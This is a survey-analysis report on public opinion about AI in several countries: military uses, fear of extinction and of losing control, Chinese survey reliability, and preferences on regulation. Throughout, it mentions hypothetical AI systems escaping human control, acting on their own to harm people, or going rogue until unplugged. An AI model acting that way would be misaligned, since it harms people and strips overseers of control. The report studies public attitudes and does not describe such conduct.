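The six military uses range from finding enemy supply routes in satellite images to proposing attacks during combat. The most extreme, a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, was the least accepted in all nine countries. Chinese respondents were the most accepting of the six uses overall, though those in Taiwan were slightly more accepting of the autonomous system. Finns were among the least accepting even though Finland borders Russia, so living near a hostile power doesn't reliably make people accept such weapons.

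In eight of the nine countries, the average answer put the autonomous system on the "appropriate" side of the midpoint, even though people there strongly agreed that machines should never decide about life and death alone. The example described a defensive system on a battlefield, which probably made it more acceptable than a machine that hunts people on its own initiative. Even so, near-unanimous support for human control in a poll does not reliably predict what people will accept when someone gives them a reason to relax that control.

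The European averages may also overstate support. In France, 28.5% of respondents chose "cannot assess" for all six military uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Respondents who did so tended to see fewer benefits in AI and to object more strongly to lethal autonomy, so the averages leave out many likely opponents.

The unexpected link between seeing more risk in AI and supporting its military use is weak. When Jungherr and colleagues compared people with similar views on other matters, each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 more points of support for military AI, compared with 0.45 for each extra point on the benefits scale. The researchers suggest two explanations for the link: fearful people may want their own state to keep up with adversaries, a pattern known as the security dilemma, and some people may see AI as powerful and so rate both its risks and its uses highly.

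Their data on trust can partly test whether fear of rivals drives support for military AI. If it does, people who distrust a threatening power should be more supportive. This was true of Germans, Italians, Spaniards and Finns who distrusted Russia, but among Americans, trust in China had almost no relationship with support. The security dilemma may well describe European feelings about Russia, but this survey offers little evidence that it explains why worried Americans accept military AI, at least where the rival is China.

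### Prompted and unprompted answers

All these figures come from people who had just read a statement about the danger. Older polls show how much that matters. In April 2023, soon after an open letter had called for a pause in AI development, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults and compared the results with a recent YouGov poll. The share of Americans who appeared to fear extinction from AI varied enormously with the question:

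| Question put to Americans in spring 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| AI is the single most likely cause of human extinction, chosen from a short list | 4% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Extinction from AI is very or somewhat likely, with no time limit (YouGov) | 44% |
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |

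The answers don't contradict one another, because a person may consider extinction from AI somewhat likely in the long run and nuclear war even more likely. "Concerned" is the most ambiguous word, since it can refer to how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, or how often someone worries about it. When Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, 72% answered a little or not at all.

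A list of possible causes still suggests AI to people who would never have thought of it. In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities instead gave 1,452 British adults three blank spaces and asked them to name the most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years. About 58% named climate change, 42% nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 25% cosmic events such as asteroids, and 9% AI. When the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, asked similar open questions, 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI.

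When YouGov gave Britons a list to choose from in 2023, 17% picked AI. The true effect of prompting may be larger than those two figures imply. Most people in the open survey filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents appear to have picked about two items each, so AI had fewer chances of being picked. Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the effect. Many people may never have considered extinction from AI but find it plausible when somebody mentions it. Others may have considered it but kept quiet for fear of looking silly, until seeing it on a list made it respectable.

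In its 2023 US survey, Rethink Priorities looked for signs that people were embarrassed to admit they thought AI likely to cause extinction. It asked respondents to guess how many other Americans thought this at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people who hide a view may still attribute it to others. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% of respondents said they held the view themselves. The gap hints at some concealment, but people may also just guess badly.

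These polls are now old, and people probably think of AI escaping control more readily than they did then. In Public First's 2026 survey of 15 countries, many people brought it up in their own words. But people still tend to give other problems higher priority. The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Although 27% thought extinction from AI likely, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

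### American polls since 2025

Most of the recent polls about extinction or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) come from the United States. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025. In it, 63% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% of respondents therefore thought loss of control was at least somewhat likely but did not think the same of extinction, so a poll about extinction alone would miss some of the concern about control.

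Public attention to these dangers rose sharply in September 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Public First polled Americans online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report on the results by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, 78% of respondents saw some risk that AI would destroy humanity. This was made up of 17% who considered it almost certain, 46% who saw a large or moderate risk and 15% who saw a small one. Another 7% saw no risk.

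Polls taken during the September warnings may have measured concern at a peak. But eleven months earlier, a majority had already told YouGov they were worried, so the warnings can't have started that concern.

Respondents in these polls often fear what other people will do with AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. The 73% figure combines these two fears, but preventing misuse and preventing loss of control call for partly different rules.

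People had to choose between the dangers, so the 33% doesn't measure how many fear autonomous AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in a poll from the same month, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Worry about autonomous AI is widespread, but most people worry more about misuse.

More people support keeping AI under human control than believe humans will lose control of it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which about eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritize human control of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about half considered it extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about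 competing with China. Respondents didn't have to choose between these aims, so the figures don't show how many would accept falling behind.

Public First did ask about that trade-off. Sputnik reports that 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI to make the technology safer, while 37% would accept the risks to stay ahead. The majority of eight in ten thus shrinks to a six-point lead when greater safety means falling behind.

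The AI Policy Institute, an American group that polls on AI policy, found even larger majorities when it surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86% want a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% say Congress should ensure that someone addresses the risk of losing control, and 82% think companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. Support for the off switch was almost as high among Republicans (83%) as among Democrats (88%). These are among the few survey questions anywhere about systems that people might be unable to stop. But they asked voters to agree or disagree with attractive proposals without mentioning any drawbacks, a format that tends to produce high agreement.

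Opinion on whether to halt development depends heavily on the alternatives offered:

- In October 2025, 64% of American adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. The institute campaigns for limits on such systems.
- In the Public First poll, 48% favoured a pause on the grounds that current systems are advanced enough, and 31% favoured continuing because of the benefits.
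- Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% chose to slow down.

Nearly two-thirds of respondents endorse a pause when asked only about that, but fewer than a third choose to stop when they can also choose to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. Core support for an outright ban on superintelligence is smaller. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think superhuman AI should never be developed. Yet more than two-thirds of voters backed a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 to pause development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. The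 bill tied the pause to the introduction of guardrails, and many voters may have supported the guardrails more than a permanent ban.

The nine-country survey has the most useful recent figures for Europe. On existential threats, Britons averaged 5.60 and the French 5.65, about the same as Americans at 5.59. This suggests that a British or French poll with YouGov's wording could find majorities like the American ones, although percentages can't be worked out from averages alone. Similarly, China's average of 4.20 on losing control could still include a large worried minority.

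## Opinion inside China, and how far the answers can be trusted

Few surveys in China ask about losing control of AI, and the most detailed one covers only students. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. These are China's two most prestigious universities, and many of their graduates will become influential.

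Corvino and Li recruited students through "Treehole" platforms, which only current students of each university can use. Participants received a random payment of between 3 and 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80) and gave their WeChat IDs to collect it. This stopped anyone from answering twice, but students had to hand over an identifier along with their opinions. About 60% of respondents were men, which the researchers believe matches the share at the two universities, although neither university publishes figures. The students volunteered, so the results may not hold even for other students at the same universities.

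Corvino and Li translated many of their questions from American polls, especially one that Rethink Priorities ran in 2023. The table shows the students' answers beside the closest American results. The remaining students were neutral or unsure.

| Question | Chinese students | Americans | American figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agreed, 7% disagreed | 35% saw more benefits than harms | Ipsos |
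| The government should regulate AI | 85% agreed, 6% disagreed | 70% in favour, 21% opposed | Rethink Priorities |
| Large AI systems should pause for at least six months | 35% agreed, 43% disagreed | 51% in favour, 25% opposed | Rethink Priorities |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought extinction from AI likely | YouGov |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% agreed, 33% disagreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
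| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 31% worried, 49% mostly unworried | 72% worried little or not at all | Rethink Priorities |
| AI will develop safely without US–Chinese cooperation | 26% agreed, 61% disagreed | No equivalent | None |

The largest difference relevant to loss of control is in the answers about a threat to the human race. The comparison is loose because the students were asked how worried they were, while YouGov asked Americans how likely extinction was. But YouGov got a similar figure when it asked about concern, and on either measure the American share is more than two and a half times the students' 17%.

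The students were not generally carefree about AI. A smaller share of them than of the Americans were unworried about its effects on their daily lives, even though the 49% includes students who called themselves "somewhat" worried. The American poll was a year earlier and covered adults of all ages, so timing and age may explain part of the difference.

When asked to rank the most likely causes of human extinction, the Chinese students placed misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them a nearly identical question.

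When the students ranked only the dangers of AI, surveillance or loss of privacy came top, with 27% of first choices. Existential risk had the next most first choices, but came third, behind misinformation, when Corvino and Li combined the full rankings. The students therefore considered extinction a more serious AI risk than inequality or bias, even though they thought other causes of extinction were more likely than AI.

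### Surveys by Chinese institutions

The Center for Long-term AI, a research organisation in Beijing led by the scientist Zeng Yi, asked students and scholars in AI-related fields about "strong AI", a term that covers both human-level AI and superintelligence. According to Corvino and Li, 76% thought people could build it, but most didn't expect it before 2050 and about 90% expected it only after 2120. The 90% figure presumably leaves out those who thought strong AI impossible. The Center published these results in May 2023, and expectations may have changed a great deal since.

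The Center also found that about 27% of Chinese respondents supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and 6% supported a six-month pause on all research on large models. But 91% wanted a mandatory framework of ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in social services. Like Americans, they were much more willing to support safeguards than a pause.

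The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution, surveyed 4,000 people in July 2019 and 5,000 in July 2023, and *Cognition and Empowerment* (Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares the results. In both surveys, the Academy aimed to represent adult internet users in 287 larger cities, a population of about 560 million. It chose 20 cities of different sizes and filled quotas in each.

Yang and Zhang report scores out of 100, calculated from answers on a five-point scale, so a score of 45 doesn't mean that 45% of people agreed. Agreement with "I worry about AI harms" rose by nearly 10 points between the two surveys, while agreement with "I am optimistic about AI" fell. People also became more anxious about failing to keep up with technology, especially those over 35 and those without a degree.

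These results cast some doubt on the idea that Chinese enthusiasm for AI has been steady. Yet in the Ipsos surveys, the share of Chinese respondents who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose between 2022 and 2025. The Ipsos surveys and the results above cover periods that overlap only briefly, so opinion may have worsened and then recovered. People may also have become more aware of particular harms while finding the products more useful.

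Chinese respondents also became less confident that their country's AI ranks among the world's best, with agreement falling from about 70 points to 60. Yang and Zhang attribute this partly to ChatGPT and to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but OpenAI did not unveil Sora until February 2024, seven months after the second survey.

In 2023, about 49% of respondents had paid attention to reports of fraudsters using AI, more than to any other recent AI story. That May, police had publicised a case in which fraudsters used AI to take 4.3 million yuan from a businessman in Fuzhou within ten minutes. Yang and Zhang don't report asking about AI escaping human control.

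### Jobs, skills and privacy

S&P Global (2026) found that about half of online adults in both China and the United States agreed that AI might replace their jobs, compared with two-thirds in South Korea and India. People in China and the United States differ far more on whether AI threatens people's control over their lives.

Surveys of particular groups have found higher figures:

- The Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business surveyed about 11,800 professionals in 2025. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) reports that 85.5% said they might lose work to AI within three years.
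- The Fudan International School of Finance surveyed 1,900 better-off families in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao. According to China Daily, four in five parents worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects. Nearly 37% expected a significant impact even in fields such as engineering, accounting and law, China Daily (2026) reported.
- Tencent Research Institute, which belongs to the technology company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 internet users. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that nearly 80% feared that AI would devalue their skills.

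Professionals and well-off parents depend on office work and education more than most people do, so these results can't represent the whole country. But state-run and commercial outlets in China have published plenty of evidence that people worry about AI, as long as the worry is about work.

By contrast, the share of people concerned about job displacement fell from 60.5% to 39.4% in a Chinese survey of more than 7,000 people, cited but not named in *Young Americans feel more threatened by AI than young Chinese. Why?* (Wei, 2026). The most common worry, at 45.8%, was that people who overuse AI will lose their own abilities.

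That worry is close to gradual loss of control, although respondents may have meant something more personal, such as a child who can't write an essay without help. Even so, the result suggests that asking about "losing control over our lives" could miss some Chinese concern about dependence on AI.

Young people seem especially enthusiastic. Sixth Tone's *Young Chinese Have Almost No Concerns About AI, Survey Finds* describes a survey of nearly 3,500 young people by the research arm of Soul, a social app. More than 60% liked or loved generative AI, and fewer than 3% disliked or hated it. The most common reason for opposing it was the replacement of human workers.

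People in China were worried about AI and privacy before ChatGPT was released. In a survey of 8,000 people by state television and Tencent Research, published in 2018, 76.3% saw some forms of AI as a threat to their privacy (Soo, 2018, *The increasing use of artificial intelligence is stoking privacy concerns in China*). The elite students' fear of surveillance was therefore not unusual.

### Who the samples leave out

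The Academy's surveys cover only internet users outside villages and small towns, who make up well under half of China's population. The nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues also reached only internet users, so all of these surveys probably overstate general optimism.

The effect on worry about jobs is harder to predict. ChinaTalk points out that a larger share of workers do physical work in China than in developed economies, while current automation mainly threatens desk jobs. A sample of city dwellers could therefore overstate fear of unemployment. Yet Yang and Zhang found slightly more fear of replacement among less educated people, whom online samples tend to miss.

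The Chinese panel left out people who are offline, but that can't explain why it worried less than the American panel about losing control of AI. If the panel missed one Chinese adult in five, and all of them would have given the highest possible answer, 7, the Chinese average would rise from 4.20 to 4.76 (0.8 × 4.20 + 0.2 × 7), still about half a point below the American average of 5.27.

Panel members may also differ from other internet users, but that would distort the comparison only if the difference were larger in China.

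### Agreeable answering

The Chinese answers on weapons may reflect a habit of agreeing with almost any statement. Jungherr and colleagues found an average of 4.98 out of 7 for the statement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable. The average was also 4.98 when they asked how appropriate it would be for a defence system to destroy enemy units without human intervention.

This pattern could come from a tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, from real disagreement between respondents, or from a belief that defensive weapons are an exception. The student survey is somewhat reassuring because students evidently felt able to disagree. Nearly two-thirds rejected the idea that AI could threaten the human race, and 61% rejected the statement that AI would develop safely without US–Chinese cooperation.

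If Chinese respondents do agree too readily with survey statements, they are less optimistic about AI than their answers suggest, but also less afraid of losing control of it, because the survey measured both by agreement. Correcting for this habit would therefore widen the gap with Americans on fear of losing control.

A general tendency to agree with survey questions also cannot explain why the Chinese panel saw more benefit than risk in AI while the others saw more risk than benefit, because that tendency raises both the benefit and risk scores.

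### Hidden views and list experiments

Preference falsification is harder to detect than agreeable answering because people who hide their views try to give plausible answers. Political scientists often test for it with a list experiment, which lets respondents reveal a view without telling anyone that they hold it.

To estimate how many people fear that the government will be unable to control AI, researchers could divide 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and says how many are true of them, without saying which. The second group does the same with a fourth statement added: "I am afraid that the government will be unable to control AI".

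If the averages are 1.60 in the first group and 2.00 in the second, the extra statement has raised the average by 0.40. This implies that about 40% of people share the fear. If only 20% admit it when asked directly, about another 20% are hiding it.

The protection fails for anyone to whom all four statements apply, because answering "four" reveals that each one does. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person. The method is also imprecise. If counts typically vary by 0.8 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8² ÷ 500 + 0.9² ÷ 500) ≈ 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The true share could easily be anywhere between 29% and 51%.

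On political questions, list experiments have found that many people in China conceal their views. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Robinson and Tannenberg tested four common measures of support for the Chinese political system and found that support on each was about 25 percentage points higher when people were asked directly than in list experiments. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024), more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did in list experiments.

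Some of that gap may come from the method. People may read a longer list less carefully and count too few statements, which would make support for the Party look lower than it is. Researchers can check for this by adding to the shorter list a statement that is true of nobody, so that both lists are equally long.

Corvino and Li, Yang and Zhang, and Jungherr and colleagues all asked about AI directly, so their surveys can't show how much worry people concealed. If concealment were on the scale found for regime support, with a quarter of the elite students hiding a fear that AI could threaten humanity, the true share with that fear would be about 42%, close to the American figure.

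Self-censorship would be less likely to explain the whole gap in the nine-country survey. If a quarter of Chinese respondents hid their fear of losing control, each would have had to lower their answer by more than four points, for example from 6 to below 2, to account for the full 1.07-point difference. People who only wanted to be cautious could have chosen the midpoint.

AI is probably a less dangerous subject than the Communist Party. Corvino and Li describe most of their questions as apolitical, except those on regulation and cooperation with the United States. The answers on both matched the government's preferences, so caution may have inflated support. But most Americans also supported regulation. The students' most common worry was surveillance, which was riskier to admit, and that so many chose it suggests fear did not silence them. Some may still have held back, which would make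 the true figure higher.

Fear of the authorities can push answers in different directions. The government promotes AI, which could discourage people from criticising the technology. But Xi Jinping has said that AI must remain under human control, so respondents can say they worry about losing control of AI without opposing official policy.

*Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed an American proposal to slow frontier AI development as "fearmongering". Chinese respondents might now see voicing concern about runaway AI as taking the American side, which may make them less willing to do it. The nine-country survey took place before this dispute, so its answers don't reflect it.

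### Why concern might be lower

Many Chinese people associate technology with rising living standards. In an essay for Asterisk, Zilan Qian points out that China went from having no high-speed rail in 2003 to 50,000 km of it in 2025, and from cash to mobile payments without widespread use of credit cards. *Little to Lose*, a study of factories in southern China, surveyed more than 2,400 workers and 600 companies and found that manufacturing workers saw themselves as benefiting from technological upgrading.

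The study covers a region where economic change brought many new jobs. In the north-east, state firms laid off huge numbers of workers in the 1990s, and Qian describes a district of Shenyang that lost half of its 300,000 industrial jobs. Surveys there might find less confidence. Growth also explains hope better than a lack of fear. Taiwan grew rich through technology too, yet people there worry much more about losing control of AI than mainland Chinese do.

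Another explanation is that people trust the state to stop a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could "pull the plug" on a rogue AI, black out the internet and detain those responsible. *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* (2026), from China's official news agency, Xinhua, gives stronger legal safeguards as a related reason, alongside everyday benefits and a society used to rapid change.

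Neither article offers survey evidence that people believe this. The nine-country data give the idea some indirect support. The gap between Chinese and American answers was smaller on the danger of *unchecked* AI than on losing control over our lives, as one would expect if Chinese respondents feared unchecked AI but trusted the state to check it. But differences between the statements could produce the same pattern. We also can't infer much about gradual loss of control from confidence in an off switch.

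Qian doubts that the government has such firm control. When OpenClaw, an AI agent that can operate a user's phone or computer, became popular in 2026, the state warned about its security, but people rushed to install it anyway.

Censorship could also keep bad news about AI from the public, but it has not suppressed all of it. Police publicised AI fraud, state television reported fears about privacy, and Yang and Zhang write that media coverage of AI's harms had grown by 2023. Chinese media seem more likely to emphasise good news about AI than to omit all the bad news. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026) describes confident articles in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that present data labelling and training robots as exciting new jobs. None of these surveys compared people who see different news about AI, so they cannot show whether such coverage reduces fear of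 losing control.

Some writers offer a cultural explanation. The Straits Times contrasts Western stories of apocalypse with a Chinese view of AI as part of nature. This is commentary, and the results from Taiwan count against it, since Taiwan shares much of the mainland's language and literary tradition.

People may also worry less about controlling very powerful AI because it seems remote, especially if they don't expect it until after 2120. Among the elite students, 50% expected AI to surpass human intelligence, compared with 67% of Americans. That 17-point gap is smaller than the gap on whether AI threatens humanity, so disbelief in superhuman AI can explain only part of the difference in views of the threat.

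Qian argues that optimism about AI often masks fear of being left behind. More than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, and many Chinese people concluded that those who fail to adapt can expect no help. Qian cites the anthropologist Xiang Biao, who describes a "last bus" mentality in which every opportunity looks like the final one. In 2023, more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses. A programmer in PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced* said that people have to use AI because everyone else does.

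Survey evidence supports part of this account. Anxiety about keeping up with technology rose between the Academy's two surveys, and Qian cites figures showing that 95% of people are willing to accept AI and 49% believe it will replace jobs. If both figures come from the same sample, at least 44% of respondents held both views. Qian argues that asking whether AI has more benefits than drawbacks can't distinguish pleasure in a technology from a belief that nobody can risk missing out on it.

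A July 2026 column in Semafor goes further and calls this the first time in living memory that people in China have met a new technology with apprehension instead of unrestrained enthusiasm. That seems exaggerated given the 2018 privacy survey, but the anxiety is real enough to have caused protests. In Wuhan, taxi drivers paralysed a robotaxi service by repeatedly ordering and cancelling rides.

Fear of being left behind can explain why people embrace a technology that they expect to threaten their jobs, but it explains low concern about loss of control less convincingly. Chinese respondents readily tell pollsters that they worry about jobs, skills and privacy, so their optimism doesn't stop them from expressing fear. Many may be more worried about competing with other people who use AI than about AI itself.

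## Whom people trust to regulate AI, and whether they want international rules

Chinese respondents worry less than Americans about losing control of AI, but they support regulating it at least as strongly. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, asking how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI requires regulation. China had the highest average, at 5.59, followed by the United Kingdom (5.54), the United States (5.40), Germany (5.30), Brazil (5.28), South Africa (5.07) and India (4.77).

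China's lead over the United Kingdom is small enough to be due to chance. Its lead over the United States is larger, but Chinese respondents rated every regulatory proposal in the survey higher than others did, which the researchers attribute to a different way of using the scale. Support in China was therefore among the highest, but may not have been the highest. Chinese answers varied less than those elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 1.00 compared with 1.59 in the United States, so few Chinese respondents can have disagreed.

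Survey respondents can agree that AI needs regulation without giving anything up, and those who agree may want very different rules. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also asked people to choose between alternatives.

### A choice between two proposals

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature matters. This experiment used three features with two versions each. Respondents might see this pair:

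| Feature | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The regulation would strengthen | people's safety against AI harms | technological innovation in AI |
| Its developers would be | government authorities | technology firms |
| It would regulate AI at the | national level | international level |

Respondents chose the proposal they preferred from each pair, then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). Someone who chose Proposal 1 may have wanted safety, distrusted technology firms or disliked international rules, and one choice isn't enough to tell which. But a computer picked each proposal's features at random, so over thousands of pairs the safety proposals came from governments about as often as from firms, and were national about as often as international. If people still chose safety proposals more often, safety itself must be the reason.

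Each person judged nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Together, the participants judged 256,302 proposals.

The main result for each feature is its marginal mean, the share of proposals with that feature that people chose. Lundgren and Tallberg found that safety beat innovation as an aim by 12 percentage points. People chose one proposal from each pair, and the two aims appeared equally often, so the marginal means were roughly 56% for safety and 44% for innovation. Governments beat technology firms, and international rules beat national ones, by only about 3 points each.

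The marginal mean for safety, 56%, understates how often people chose safety when the two proposals had different aims. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so safety proposals in those pairs could win only half the time. Without those pairs, safety won about 60% of the time ((0.56 − 0.43 × 0.5) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.605). By the same calculation, international rules won about 53% of the time against national ones, a much weaker preference.

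### What each country preferred

The overall figures hide differences between countries, especially on international rules.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or technology firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Safety, but not significantly | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
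| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |

The Chinese preference for safety over innovation has a p-value of 0.072. If Chinese people had no preference between the two, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7 times in 100. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5 in 100, which it is without the survey weights. Chinese people therefore probably prefer safety, but only slightly.

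One would expect a public that worries less about AI to have a weaker preference for safety. Across the seven countries, people who saw AI as a risk or thought its consequences were unpredictable chose safety more often. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may also give more weight to economic growth. Seven countries are too few to separate these explanations.

People on the left and right had similar preferences on all of these questions, but respondents with high incomes, university education and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did. Officials and executives who work on AI policy mostly belong to this group, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety.

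In the experiment, people in Germany and the United Kingdom, the two European countries included, preferred international rules, but people in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not. The researchers compare this with trade and environmental policy, where people's views tend to reflect their country's competitive position. A country that leads in AI has more to lose from rules that apply to every country.

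Chinese respondents preferred national rules, but this does not mean they rejected international ones. In the combined results for all countries, even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale, and Chinese respondents rated every option higher than others did. People favoured international rules more for AI in warfare than for AI in the workplace or policing, perhaps because one country's weapons clearly endanger other countries.

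### How firm the preferences are

The experiment suggests that opinion on international rules is weakly formed. Respondents chose the first proposal in each pair 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal more than offering international rules did. This shows that people made many choices without much thought, but it doesn't bias the results, because every feature appeared equally often in both positions.

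The preference for international over national rules also grew as people went through the questions. It was 2.8 points larger in the third set than in the first, a big change given that it averaged only about 3 points. By the third set, respondents had read about three uses of AI and compared many proposals, so some may have formed a view on international rules only while answering.

About 39% of respondents failed an attention check, including 43.5% of Americans and 31% of Chinese respondents. This overstates the problem of inattention because the check was demanding. It looked like an ordinary question about news sources, and only people who read the full text would know to ignore the question and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". Preferences were slightly stronger among the 8,631 people who passed.

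The samples came from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education. In the United Kingdom only 3% of respondents had a low level of education, so the polling company gave some of them more than 16 times the weight of an average respondent. British results could therefore depend heavily on a few people, although the unweighted results point the same way.

### Is policy out of step with citizens?

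Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the world's main approaches to AI regulation are "systematically misaligned with citizen demand". In their view, the European Union comes closest to what people want because it emphasises safety, public authority and international cooperation. The United States is furthest away because it emphasises innovation, industry and national freedom of action. They think China matches public preferences on government authority but departs from them on international rules and, to some extent, on safety.

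The Chinese results don't support the claim about China. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, which China's approach offers, and only slightly preferred safety. China's policy differs from the average preference across the seven countries, but this experiment gives little reason to think it conflicts with Chinese opinion.

The case is stronger for the United States, where people clearly preferred safety to innovation and governments to technology firms. But Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the case holds for only two of the three features.

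A harder problem is that the proposals were abstract and didn't tell participants the downsides of greater safety, such as a delayed medicine or a lost contract. The introductory texts did mention the benefits of AI, which makes the experiment fairer than a poll that describes only dangers, but participants still had to choose between two attractive aims. A 60% preference could shrink once a specific law threatened people's jobs.

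The "international level" was equally vague, since it could mean a treaty between the United States and China, a United Nations agency, or technical standards agreed among allies. No proposal specified which countries would take part or what would happen if one cheated. An American who would welcome rules that China obeyed but oppose rules that China could secretly break could not express both views.

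"AI harms" also covered much more than loss of control. The term could mean unfair dismissal by software in the workplace questions, and mass surveillance in those on policing. The experiment shows that Germans, Britons and Americans tend to put safety first when they have to choose, but not how much they would give up to keep advanced AI under human control, or how they would react if a rival refused to do the same.

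### Trust in regulators

In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the European Union and several governments to regulate the use of AI effectively. *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* gives the medians for the EU, the United States and China. Pew reports the figure for people's own countries separately.

| Regulator | Trust (%) | Do not trust (%) |
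|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

Ten of the 25 countries surveyed were European, but the European Union was also well ahead of the other two powers outside its member states. A median of 54% trusted it to regulate AI in the nine member states surveyed, compared with 48% in the other 16 countries. The survey did not include mainland China, so it didn't measure how far Chinese people trust their own government to regulate AI. The closest evidence is the conjoint experiment, in which the preference for governments over technology firms was stronger in China than in any other country.

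Americans trusted the European Union to regulate AI about as much as they trusted their own country. In the same survey, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not, while 43% trusted the European Union and 40% did not. Only 13% trusted China, and 76% did not. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States, compared with 36% of Democrats. The president at the time was a Republican.

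Trust in the European Union (EU) to regulate AI varied within Europe. Around seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the EU to do so, compared with around four in ten Greeks and Italians. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU, compared with 78% of everyone else. Age made more difference to trust in China. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

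These answers partly reflect how much people like a country or institution. In Turkey, 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. Probably few Turks know American AI policy well enough for that to explain the gap. A diplomatic dispute could therefore change how much people trust a regulator even if its rules stayed the same.

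Pew Research Center also found that people who were mainly excited about AI generally trusted regulators more. Among Greeks, for example, 62% of the mainly excited trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with 30% of the mainly concerned. Trust in people's own country to regulate AI followed the same pattern. This gives some support to the idea that Chinese people worry less about AI because they trust the state to control it. But enthusiasm for AI could instead make people less critical of its regulators.

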